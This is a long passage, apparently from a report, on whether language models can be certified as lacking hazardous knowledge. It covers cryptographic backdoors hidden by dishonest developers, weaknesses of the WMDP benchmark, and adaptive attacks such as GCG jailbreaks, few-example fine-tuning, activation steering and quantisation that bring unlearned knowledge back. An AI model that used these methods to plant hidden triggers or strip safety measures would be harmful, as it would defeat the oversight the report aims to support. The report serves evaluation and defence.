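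Work on language models remains much more limited. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified mechanism at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but the mechanism only closes quotation marks. The proof covers a specially built component on a specified set of inputs, and does not show how the original model does the task.

A proof about the valve would also need a mathematical rule for recognising disclosure, including in paraphrase, in other units or in code. Even if someone wrote that rule and proved that no prompt could make the model disclose the information, the model might still contain it. An attacker with the weights can train the model further, and the proof would not apply to the altered model.

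### A developer who hides the knowledge on purpose

The contrived model that responds to a single prompt becomes a practical concern if the developer is dishonest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a developer can build a model that behaves normally for everyone except those who hold a secret key. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company could later sell customers a service that tells them which final digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved.

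The method relies on digital signatures, which let the owner of a secret key sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. The developer adds a component that treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The component overrides the original classifier's decision only if the signature is valid. The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

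This backdoor can be added to any classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would mean forging a signature. A tester who has the weights cannot feasibly find such an input either, but might notice that the network contains a component for checking signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that component, so theirs is a black-box result, meaning that the backdoor is undetectable to someone who sees only inputs and outputs.

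Their theorem concerns classifiers, but the idea extends to language models. A developer could build a model that states the valve's pressure only when the prompt contains a valid signature. The developer could also encrypt the figure inside the weights and put the decryption key in the prompt. Nobody without the key could read the figure, even with the weights, so a certificate that covered only outside attackers might be true as written.

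The backdoor is useful to someone who cannot carry the secret figure out of a building but can arrange for an approved model to leave it. In principle, this could be an employee of a weapons laboratory, or a contractor who writes the training software and never sees the documents. A developer who knows the figure could also tell an accomplice directly, without using a backdoor.

The white-box result, where the tester has the weights, is stronger but applies to far fewer networks. It covers random Fourier features, a method in which the computer chooses the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the output layer. The dishonest developer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the network from a clean one, even with the weights and training data, unless it can solve certain problems about lattices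 (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar construction works for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who learns how one input was changed to trigger it can change others in the same way.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept, and neither construction resembles a modern language model. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, have since proved a white-box result for pretrained image classifiers, under a related assumption. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models but relies on a method of scrambling programs that Choudhary and colleagues consider impractical. Nobody has yet built a practical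 backdoor in a large language model and proved that an auditor with the weights cannot find it.

The black-box result means that a certifier who distrusts the developer cannot rely on questioning the model, because asking more questions does not make a signature easier to forge. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can rebuild any network so that it behaves the same but ordinary training steps do not change its weights. An auditor would probably find the unchanged weights suspicious but would still not have the key.

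Such a certifier needs control over how the developer trains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the developer prove that it ran an agreed algorithm, using random numbers that the certifier supplies or that several independent parties generate together. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. The approach is also much harder to apply when the developer designs the training method than when it only provides computing power. Thudi and colleagues also recommend proofs of computation, based on their work on forged training logs.

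### If the developer is honest

Most developers presumably do not plant backdoors, and testing is considerably more informative when we can assume there are none. That assumption is reasonable for, say, a national laboratory that wants to lend its own model to another part of the same agency. If nobody has hidden the figure behind a cryptographic lock, a skilled tester has a real chance of finding it, and a long series of failed attempts is evidence that little remains to find.

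An honest developer can still be wrong about its own model. Approximate unlearning may suppress the figure without removing it, and the developer may believe it is gone. An unusual prompt or a little further training could then bring it back. The number of possible prompts and the difficulty of verification also don't depend on who trained the model.

Honest developers also build on other people's work. Choudhary and colleagues note that anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and people who download it must judge it from the weights alone. A backdoor planted before the secret training could not contain the valve's pressure, but it might disable the refusals that a later developer added.

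A certificate can list the supplier's honesty as an assumption, and some buyers will accept that. A government buying from a foreign supplier probably should not, because it wants a certificate so that it does not have to take the supplier's word.

### Working the answer out again

A model can also recover removed knowledge by inferring it from facts it is supposed to keep. For example, it may still be able to work out the Corvane's pressure by doubling the Delmar's.

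*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines this formally. Let K be the facts a model knew before unlearning, U the facts it has lost, and R a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The model has deeply unlearned a target fact k if k does not follow from K∖U, the facts that remain, under the rules in R. If the model has lost k but can still deduce it, the unlearning is superficial. In the valve example, removing either the comparison or the Delmar's pressure breaks the deduction. Removing the comparison is probably better, since customers may have good reasons to ask about the Delmar.

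Finding which facts to remove is harder when many of them support the target. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing backwards from the target to the premises from which a model could reconstruct it. It criticises two common unlearning benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, for not checking whether related knowledge makes this reconstruction possible. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) proposes such a check. Testers extract related facts from the unlearned model, and a powerful language model judges whether the target follows from them. The method also accounts for how confident the unlearned model is, because it may hold a fact only weakly.

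These methods work best when someone can list the facts and rules, as with family relationships. The rules that matter for a weapon design include much of physics and engineering, which nobody can write down in full. The deduction can also happen outside the certified model. An attacker can extract the premises from it and give them to an engineer or a more capable model, so a certificate could become outdated when somebody else releases a better model.

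Removing the premises can also damage the model. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer who wants a model to know nothing about tigers. The model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Removing the definition of a tiger leaves the concepts it is built from in place, and removing "striped" damages the model's knowledge of zebras.

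### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Language models can learn from their prompts, so a user who knows a definition the model lacks can supply it. For example, a user can write that a tiger is a big, striped cat and then ask questions about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". It works even against exact unlearning, because a model that never encountered the word can still use the definition. They argue from illustrations and do not measure how often it succeeds, but people rely on the same ability whenever they give a model a document to read.

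They conclude that developers who want to control a model's output also need to filter prompts and answers. Filtering may help a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not a developer that publishes the weights.

Whether a certificate should cover these two routes depends on its purpose. A privacy regulator that has ordered a company to remove a person's file may accept retraining equivalence, which permits inference from other data. A certificate for a state secret has to cover inference, because the damage is the same whether the model memorized the pressure or calculated it.

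Reintroduction needs a limit, because no model could pass if the attacker were allowed to paste in the secret test report, and failure would not be evidence about the model's weights. A sensible rule would give two groups of attackers the same fixed collection of documents, with one group using the model being certified and the other using a reference model. If the first group recovered the pressure more often, that model would have contributed something beyond the documents and the reference model.

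That comparison is less reassuring for hazardous skills. A reference model that knows ordinary biology might help a user who can supply a few missing steps, and the certified model could pass while giving just as much help. If the purpose is to prevent harm, the test should compare the certified model's users with people who have no model. A model with good general knowledge of biology might never pass that test, and a developer might have to choose between the certificate and a useful model.

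### What a certifier can still claim

Testing can prove some claims about every input if the set of inputs is small enough to test in full. Suppose a certifier writes 200 questions about the valve, translates each into 50 languages and asks for the answer in 30 units or formats. That makes 300,000 prompts, and a computer can run them all with the model's random choices switched off. If the figure never appears, the certifier has proved that the model does not disclose it for those prompts under those settings. Extending the result to any other prompt requires a further argument, such as a statistical confidence bound, which applies to prompts drawn at random from a defined collection.

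A certifier can also make a claim limited to a stated attacker and a stated amount of effort. For the valve, it might read: "Three teams had the weights, the listed public documents, a description of the unlearning method, $100,000 of computing and three months. They recovered the opening pressure no more often than from the reference model." This claim describes only what happened, so it can be true even if a fourth team later succeeds. To predict how other attackers would do, the certifier has to argue that the three teams were at least as capable as the people the certificate is meant to guard against.

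The certifier would also have to state whether they assume the developer is honest and, if not, who controlled the training and supplied the random numbers. They should specify in advance what would make them withdraw the certificate. For the valve, they could withdraw it if any repeatable method, within the stated budget, recovers the pressure from the certified weights more often than from the reference model.

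## What hazardous-knowledge benchmarks measure and what they miss

Researchers who say they have removed hazardous knowledge from a model usually support the claim with the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test together with an unlearning method. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right.

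### Questions close to the hazard

Li and colleagues began with threat models, which describe how a language model might help someone carry out an attack. The biology model runs from the first idea for a weapon through design, construction and testing. The cybersecurity model runs from studying a target to what the attacker does after breaking in. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might face at these stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000.

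A public test could not contain the dangerous information itself, so WMDP's questions cover material close to it. The paper gives a recipe for smallpox as an example of what the questions leave out, and the function of mitochondria as harmless biology that a model should keep. The questions cover topics between these two, such as reverse genetics, a set of techniques for reconstructing viruses. Li and colleagues describe this material as a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazard, and expect a model that loses it to lose much of the hazardous knowledge too. They also removed anything sensitive or subject to American export controls.

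This screening made it possible to publish the test, but it also makes the score indirect evidence about the most dangerous knowledge. A model could fail every WMDP question and still have learned a secret method from a document that the questions do not cover. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that models may also combine seemingly harmless information for harmful purposes, and testers might not think to ask about it.

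WMDP has no nuclear questions, although the White House order that Li and colleagues cite as motivation covers nuclear weapons. A weapons laboratory would have to write its own test. That test would probably be classified, so outside researchers could not use it to check the laboratory's results.

### The unlearning method published with WMDP

The method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations at an intermediate layer, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, write the quantity to minimise on hazardous text as

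forget loss = average of ‖M(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

Here x is a hazardous text, M(x) is its activations at the chosen layer, u is a list of random numbers and c sets their scale. A second term, the retain loss, penalises changes to the activations on ordinary text. Training minimises the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss, where λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping.

The later layers then receive something close to noise when a user asks about a hazardous topic. But the formula only requires the activations at one point in the network to look random. It doesn't require the information to be removed from the weights, so earlier layers might still hold the knowledge.

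The Center for AI Safety's summary, *The WMDP Benchmark*, reports that the method, then called CUT, reduced WMDP scores to random chance and left MMLU scores nearly unchanged. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and researchers commonly use it to check whether unlearning has damaged the rest of the model.

### TOFU, MUSE and RWKU

Other unlearning benchmarks test different kinds of knowledge. In TOFU, researchers train a model on biographies of fictional authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The model cannot have read about these authors anywhere else. MUSE uses the same procedure with news articles and Harry Potter books, and tests for both exact wording and facts. RWKU tests knowledge of famous people that the model learned in its ordinary training.

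TOFU and MUSE first add the knowledge to a model, which allows a clean comparison with the original. But Fan and colleagues found that this extra training substantially reduced a model's ability to follow instructions, even before unlearning began. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) also object in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that newly added facts are less entangled with a model's other knowledge than facts in a deployed model would be. None of the three was designed to test knowledge of weapons.

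### What a score of 25% can mean

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, scores 69% on WMDP biology, which gives a k of about 0.59. A score of 25% gives a k of zero, but this indicates complete ignorance only if the model is answering as well as it can. A model that contains the knowledge to answer every question but picks letters at random also scores about 25%. So does one so badly damaged that it gives the same letter every time, if the correct answers are evenly spread over the four letters.

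The formula also assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge can only guess. Fan and colleagues reprint a WMDP question about the risk of obtaining complete virus particles while synthesising a virus's genome. The options include "Limiting access to genome information" and "Re-creating dangerous pathogens". Someone who has never studied virology would probably choose the second. A reference model trained without hazardous material might therefore score above the 25% expected from guessing. If so, a score of exactly 25% would suggest suppression or damage.

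A model can reach the chance level without any change to its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes software that steers a model's activations away from the target topic as the model runs. The software reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, another open model, on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Anyone with a copy of the weights can restore the original accuracy by running the model without that software.

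Filters have a similar effect. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, used a language model to write short refusal rules from the forget set, then checked each incoming question against them. On the two models they tested, the filter refused more than 93% of the questions in every WMDP subject but about 3% of MMLU questions. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that a different filter, ECO, outperformed other methods, but did not count it as unlearning because it leaves the original weights, and possibly the hazardous knowledge, intact.

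### The same score before an attack, and different scores after it

Two models with almost the same WMDP score can differ greatly in how easily an attacker recovers the answers. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) added attacks to WMDP in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, a preprint posted in August 2026, and called the result WMDP++. They tested each unlearned model with three jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, and reported the highest accuracy any of them achieved. The most effective was usually GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for text that makes the right answer more likely when placed before a question.

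They also wrote "boundary" questions about safe topics close to the hazardous ones. The table shows some of their biology results. RMU works as described above. SimNPO treats texts in the forget set as examples of bad answers and trains the model away from them, while ELM trains the model to respond as a novice would.

| Model and method | WMDP biology | After the strongest jailbreak | MMLU | Boundary questions |
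|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B, simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 28% |

On Llama, RMU and simNPO look equally successful based only on accuracy before the jailbreak. The jailbreak recovers about four-fifths of the accuracy that simNPO had removed, but very little of what RMU had removed.

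Diamant and colleagues raised the WMDP accuracy of Zephyr treated with ELM from 27% to 56% without a jailbreak, by placing ordinary school and college biology questions, with their answers, before each WMDP question. This was slightly higher than any of the jailbreaks achieved. The examples came from MMLU, so the prompt did not have to supply the hazardous material. The same prompting did not work on the other methods.

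The jailbreak results are only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover. For simNPO on Zephyr, the best attack reached 41%, below the 46% the model scored with no attack. A better attack would presumably have done at least as well as asking the questions normally.

A test can also overstate what a model knows by giving away the answer. Diamant and colleagues abandoned a fourth attack, PAIR, because the prompts it generated contained clues. In one prompt, a remark about whooping cough bacteria changing their surface proteins came just before a question about how the bacteria evade vaccines. Fan and colleagues cite a general principle from Zhili Feng and others that an evaluation should give the model as little information as possible. Multiple-choice questions fit this principle poorly because the correct answer is always among the options.

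### Training against a fixed form of question

A developer can lower a model's score by training it to fail questions asked in one way. Peleg and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model with 3 billion weights, using 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster. To make the model forget these facts, they trained it only on direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. They then tested it with rephrased direct questions, indirect questions that describe the event without naming it, and reverse questions that supply the fact and ask for the event. They counted a fact as known if the model revealed it in response to any variant.

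RMU appeared to work well on direct questions, where the share of known facts fell from 92% to 4%. But the share rose to 80% when Peleg and colleagues added the indirect questions, and it was 100% on reverse questions.

The reverse figure is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has forgotten the number of seconds could still identify Challenger from a question about a shuttle that broke apart just after liftoff. The indirect figure is harder to explain away. But the experiment covers one well-known event and one small model, and hazardous technical knowledge may behave differently.

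The training data was then expanded to include reverse questions and a wider range of facts to keep. For NPO, the method that simNPO simplifies, this lowered the share of facts known on reworded reverse questions from 92% to zero. The model may have lost the facts, or it may have learned to avoid another form of question. The indirect questions help to separate these possibilities because the model never trained on them. On direct and indirect questions combined, the share fell from 28% to 12%, so some of the improvement carried over to a new form of question. After RMU, the model still revealed 68% of the facts on the same combination.

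WMDP is public, so a developer can also tune a method until it gets the desired score. Diamant and colleagues chose settings for several methods by looking for the largest drop in WMDP accuracy with the smallest drop in MMLU accuracy. This is a normal way to compare methods at their best, but a certifier would need questions the developer had never seen, because tuning on the test makes the score weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

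### Answers in the model's own words

Unlearning can have different effects on a model's ability to choose a multiple-choice answer and its ability to explain one. Fan and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each resulting model on WMDP questions, both by the option it selected and by the answer it wrote. A second model judged whether the correct answer followed from the written one. The original Llama's written answers passed this test on 70% of questions.

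RMU scored 27% on multiple-choice questions, barely above chance, and passed on 16% when it wrote its own answers. Fan and colleagues treat these passes as target knowledge that someone could still recover. But the question in their printed example still lists the options, so a model could pass some questions by guessing. ELM passed on 38%, which is harder to explain by guessing. Two other judges gave similar results, so the differences between methods probably do not depend on the judge.

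NPO scored 28% on multiple choice, almost the same as RMU, but only 2% in free form. The low free-form score partly reflects the model's trouble writing at all, so it doesn't by itself show better unlearning. In the same printed example, the model just repeats the fragment "@nate". The paper's analysis of the model's internal scores found that NPO had pushed all four answer letters down to similarly low values, while malformed text scored much higher. NPO also did much worse than RMU on free-form tests of arithmetic and following instructions, although the two looked comparable on multiple-choice tests of general ability.

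Even the free-form version of WMDP tests one fact at a time. Making a weapon requires someone to put steps in the right order, choose between alternatives and work out why a step failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge one consequence, which is that a model with a high score may lack the reasoning ability to combine its knowledge into a sequence of steps. A low score could also mislead, because a model might lose many of the isolated facts and still be a useful guide to someone who can look them up. A biosecurity official would therefore need a test of the whole task.

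### Facts that appear on both sides

Unlearning experiments use a forget set and a retain set, and the same fact can appear in both. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap in the MUSE benchmark. Software converted each set into a list of simple facts, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School", and looked for exact matches. About 32% of the facts in the news forget set also appeared in the retain set, as did 34% of those in the books forget set.

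A model retrained without the forget set would still learn these facts, so a test that counts knowing them as a failure is unfair to the unlearning method. Jiang and colleagues generated more than 126,000 questions from the news articles and removed those about shared facts, which left about 70,000. The number of answers that appeared to show remembered knowledge fell by 71% to 73% on a measure that compares words, and by 58% to 59% on one that compares meanings. Part of that fall came from having fewer questions, but for one of the methods the proportion of such answers also fell, from about 14% to 7% on the word measure.

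The figures are approximate because the software makes mistakes. In a manual check, only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate.

Leaving out shared facts is appropriate when testing for retraining equivalence, but not when testing whether a model knows a state secret. If the Corvane valve's pressure appears in both a secret report and an overlooked manual, a test that excludes shared facts would not detect that the model can disclose it.

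MUSE also covers very little of what it is supposed to test. Jiang and colleagues estimate that its 100 questions for each collection touch 0.8% of the facts in the news forget set and 7.1% of those in the books. By the word measure, one unlearned model gave no remembered answers to MUSE's 100 book questions, but 1,435 to the researchers' own 112,000. By the measure of meaning, the model seemed to remember 34 of the answers to the same 100 questions after unlearning, compared with 15 before. Sampling error and faulty automatic judging may each explain part of these results.

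### Damage that a general test does not detect

MMLU is so broad that a model can lose most of its knowledge in one specialised area without much change in its overall score. This is why Diamant and colleagues added the boundary questions. They had GPT-5.2 identify 25 topics in each of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity sections, then write four safe, expert-level questions on each.

RMU reduced Zephyr's accuracy on the biology boundary questions from 98% to 47%, while its MMLU score fell by about one point. Even on MMLU's school and college biology questions, accuracy fell by only three points. ELM had a similar effect on Llama in cybersecurity, reducing its boundary score from 97% to 38% and its MMLU score by six points.

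These numbers warrant caution. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The original Llama answered all 100 biology boundary questions correctly, but only 69% of those in WMDP biology. The new questions may be much easier than the hazardous ones they were meant to resemble, or their wording may give away the answers. The drop in accuracy is still too large to dismiss, especially if the questions are easy.

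Some of the safe knowledge that ELM appears to remove is also still in the model, but the model has stopped using it. After ELM, Zephyr scored 28% on the boundary questions, but 93% when the prompt began with other boundary questions and their answers.

The boundary scores also affect how we should interpret RMU's resistance to jailbreaks on Llama. Diamant and colleagues describe this result as robust erasure, but the model scored 26% on safe biology, which is close to chance, and lost 20 points on MMLU. A separate Llama model that they unlearned on cybersecurity scored 23% on MMLU. A jailbreak is unlikely to recover hazardous knowledge from a model that can no longer answer general-knowledge questions. We therefore cannot tell from these results whether RMU removed the hazardous knowledge or broke the model's ability to answer, which someone with the weights might be able to repair.

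According to Diamant and colleagues, Thaker and others also found in 2025 that the benchmarks are weak measures of progress because they don't test forgetting and retention where the two overlap. One response is a benchmark called BLUR, which combines a question the model should refuse with one it should answer in the same prompt.

### The missing attacker

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed research up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and concluded that evaluations built around TOFU, RWKU, WMDP and MUSE are good at detecting suppression but "fall short of certifying removal" when an attacker tries to recover the knowledge. Most published evaluations assume the attacker can only submit prompts. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, their term for retraining equivalence, and they found no method that achieves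 it. They also list standardised evaluation as an open problem.

WMDP++ fills part of this gap, because one of its attacks, GCG, uses the model's weights. But WMDP++ runs the same types of attack against every model, whereas an adaptive attack is designed around how a particular developer removed the knowledge. Its attacks also don't change the weights. Fan and colleagues changed them by training further on the forget set, and found that this brought back some of the knowledge.

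### How developers use WMDP

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists unlearning alongside training-data filtering in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) as a way to limit what a model can do, but adds a caveat about effectiveness. This does not mean that developers treat a WMDP score as proof that unlearning worked.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) does mention WMDP. The company says that it reviews outside standards and industry practices every year and integrates them into its benchmarks, and gives "aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus" as an example. This treats WMDP as a measure of dangerous capability, and makes no claim about unlearning. A later version of the framework took effect in June 2026.

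Outside assessors have found AI companies' safety frameworks too vague to hold the companies to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Naming a benchmark does not solve this problem unless the company also says what score would change its decision.

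### What the benchmark's creators claimed

Li and colleagues call WMDP a proxy, not a certificate, and say that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They built it because most tests of dangerous capabilities were private and covered only a few specific risks, which made it hard for outside researchers to work on reducing such risks. Because WMDP is free and automatic, laboratories can compare methods on the same questions, and most of the critics discussed here used it to show what was wrong with existing methods.

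The paper makes stronger claims about RMU. It reports that neither adversarial attacks nor simple probes could recover the unlearned knowledge, and claims that an unlearned model lacks hazardous knowledge even when jailbroken. The later results on indirect questions make that claim hard to accept in general, although RMU resisted jailbreaks better than most of the methods Diamant and colleagues tested.

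Li and colleagues also describe unlearning as "one piece of a larger sociotechnical solution" and recommend it mainly to companies that keep their weights private. Such a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security researchers. That arrangement does not help a government that wants to release a model's weights.

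## Adaptive red-teaming

Red-teamers act as attackers and try to make a system fail. Adaptive red-teamers first study how the developer protected the system, then design attacks against that protection. Certifying that a network lacks specific knowledge requires this kind of test because a ready-made attack can fail even when the knowledge is still in the weights.

RMU is an unlearning method that makes a model's activations meaningless when the model detects a hazardous topic. Its creators reported in March 2024 that GCG, an automated search for jailbreak text, could not recover the unlearned knowledge. That September, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues adapted GCG to RMU by searching for text that keeps the model from detecting the topic. Using only six WMDP biology questions, they found text that raised a Zephyr model's accuracy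 on the biology test after RMU from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. With the ready-made jailbreaks that Diamant and colleagues tried on Zephyr after RMU, accuracy reached at most 36.4%.

Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as a failure if even one method recovers substantial accuracy. The method must either leave the weights unchanged or change them using data largely unrelated to the target knowledge. Otherwise the attacker might be reteaching the model the material.

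To design such attacks, testers need the unlearned weights, a description of the removal method and, ideally, the model as it was before unlearning. A real attacker may not have all of these. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing under harsher conditions than those expected in use, as engineers design buildings to bear several times their intended load. Keeping the method secret would also do little to protect a published model. Shankar and colleagues point out that anyone can look up the architecture of the major open models, and often whether the developer applied a particular unlearning procedure.

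### Prompts only

An attacker who can only submit prompts has the least access, but can use software to write and try thousands of them. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) built a search in which one language model writes attacking prompts and the unlearned model answers them. The search scores each answer by how much of the hidden fact it reveals, and the first model then rewrites the most successful prompts. The search can run for five rounds and try 4,220 prompts on each question.

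One target was a Llama model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. On 100 WMDP biology questions, it revealed 32% of the answers when asked normally and 93% under the search. Sampling 1,000 answers without refining the prompt reached 66%, so adapting to the model's responses made a considerable difference. Other unlearning methods resisted the search better on the same questions. After SimNPO, the search raised the figure only from 22% to 33%. But on TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, SimNPO was the weakest of the seven methods, and the figure rose from 2% to 60%. A method's resistance on one body of knowledge therefore poorly predicts its resistance on another.

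These figures probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained, because the model that writes the prompts is given the hidden answer. On a multiple-choice question, the search rewards any prompt that makes the right letter more probable, and it might find one even for a model without knowledge of the subject. On TOFU, a prompt could contain a hint, and the same problem led Diamant and colleagues to drop an attack from their own tests. Rybak and colleagues compare REBEL with two simpler attacks on the same unlearned models, but neither comparison shows how often the search would succeed against a model that never had the knowledge.

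A tester can reduce this problem by searching for one piece of text that works on every question, because that text cannot contain the individual answers or favour the right letter each time. Che and colleagues used only attacks of this kind, and Łucki's team also searched for such text.

An attack that recovers correct multiple-choice answers does not always produce a useful assistant. Łucki's team found that some of their attacks restored fluent conversation, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. The attacks that recovered the most WMDP answers did not necessarily restore the model's ability to converse. An attacker seeking a short secret, like the Corvane valve's pressure, needs only the right answer, but a tester checking for a practical skill would also have to check whether the attacked model can explain anything.

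### A fine-tuning service

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can reject examples about weapons, but an attacker may succeed without such examples.

Łucki's team took a Zephyr model that had been unlearned with RMU and fine-tuned it on ten examples from the retain set, which contains biology the model is supposed to keep. Its accuracy on WMDP rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, while its accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points. The same fine-tuning raised the WMDP accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO from 29.5% to 52.7%. With 1,000 examples, both models recovered fully, as did a comparison model trained only to refuse hazardous questions. The team concludes that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does.

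This is a relearning attack, a short period of further training meant to bring back removed knowledge without teaching it from scratch. Łucki's team had the weights, but an attacker could run much the same attack through a service that accepts training examples. Qi and others had earlier used as few as ten examples to remove the restrictions on GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI has never published.

### Full weights

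Someone with the weights can choose every detail of the training and can also change how the model runs. Łucki's team compared the activations of the original and unlearned models at each layer and found a consistent difference. When they subtracted this difference as the RMU model ran, its WMDP accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original's 64.4%. They changed no weights, so the unlearned model must still have contained the information needed to answer. Under the same attack, the NPO model reached only 45.1%. NPO may have removed more of the knowledge, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points.

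Che's team made the widest comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved each model at eight stages of unlearning and added one published model, for a total of 65. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which alter a model's activations or weights. The table shows WMDP biology accuracy for some of the methods, and a score out of ten for the quality of the model's written answers before any attack.

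| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, trains the model to process hazardous text differently from before. It looks almost perfect against prompt attacks, but tampering brings back nearly all the hazardous knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, did much better, but its written answers were so poor that the result means little. In the table, a prompt attack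 also lifted the original model from 70% to 75%, so part of any gain may come from better test-taking.

Fine-tuning results matter even for a model whose weights stay private. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own unpublished prompt attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A tester can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might recover. The estimate can be too cautious, because prompts entered through a website might never recover the knowledge that fine-tuning does.

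Developers can also train against relearning attacks. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly train a copy of the model to relearn the forget set and use that copy to choose which of the main model's weights to change. They report a 40% improvement over their adapted version of TAR. But they tested only models with up to a billion weights, and they chose the settings that gave the best results after one fixed form of relearning. A different attack might do better, so a certifier would need attacks the developer had not trained against. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether the knowledge is gone or just harder to recover.

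### Knowledge that returns when the weights are rounded

Unlearned knowledge can also return without an attacker, when a user quantises the model. The most popular formats store each weight in four bits, which allows only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that four-bit copies of unlearned models tend to recover knowledge from the forget set. Eight-bit copies behave much like the full-precision model.

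Quantising a model rounds its weights, which can undo the small changes that unlearning makes. Suppose 0.01000 and 0.01084 are neighbouring values in a four-bit format, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.01020 to 0.01021. Both round to 0.01000, so the quantised weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that the typical changes existing methods made to each weight of an eight-billion-weight Llama were between 47 and 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between values.

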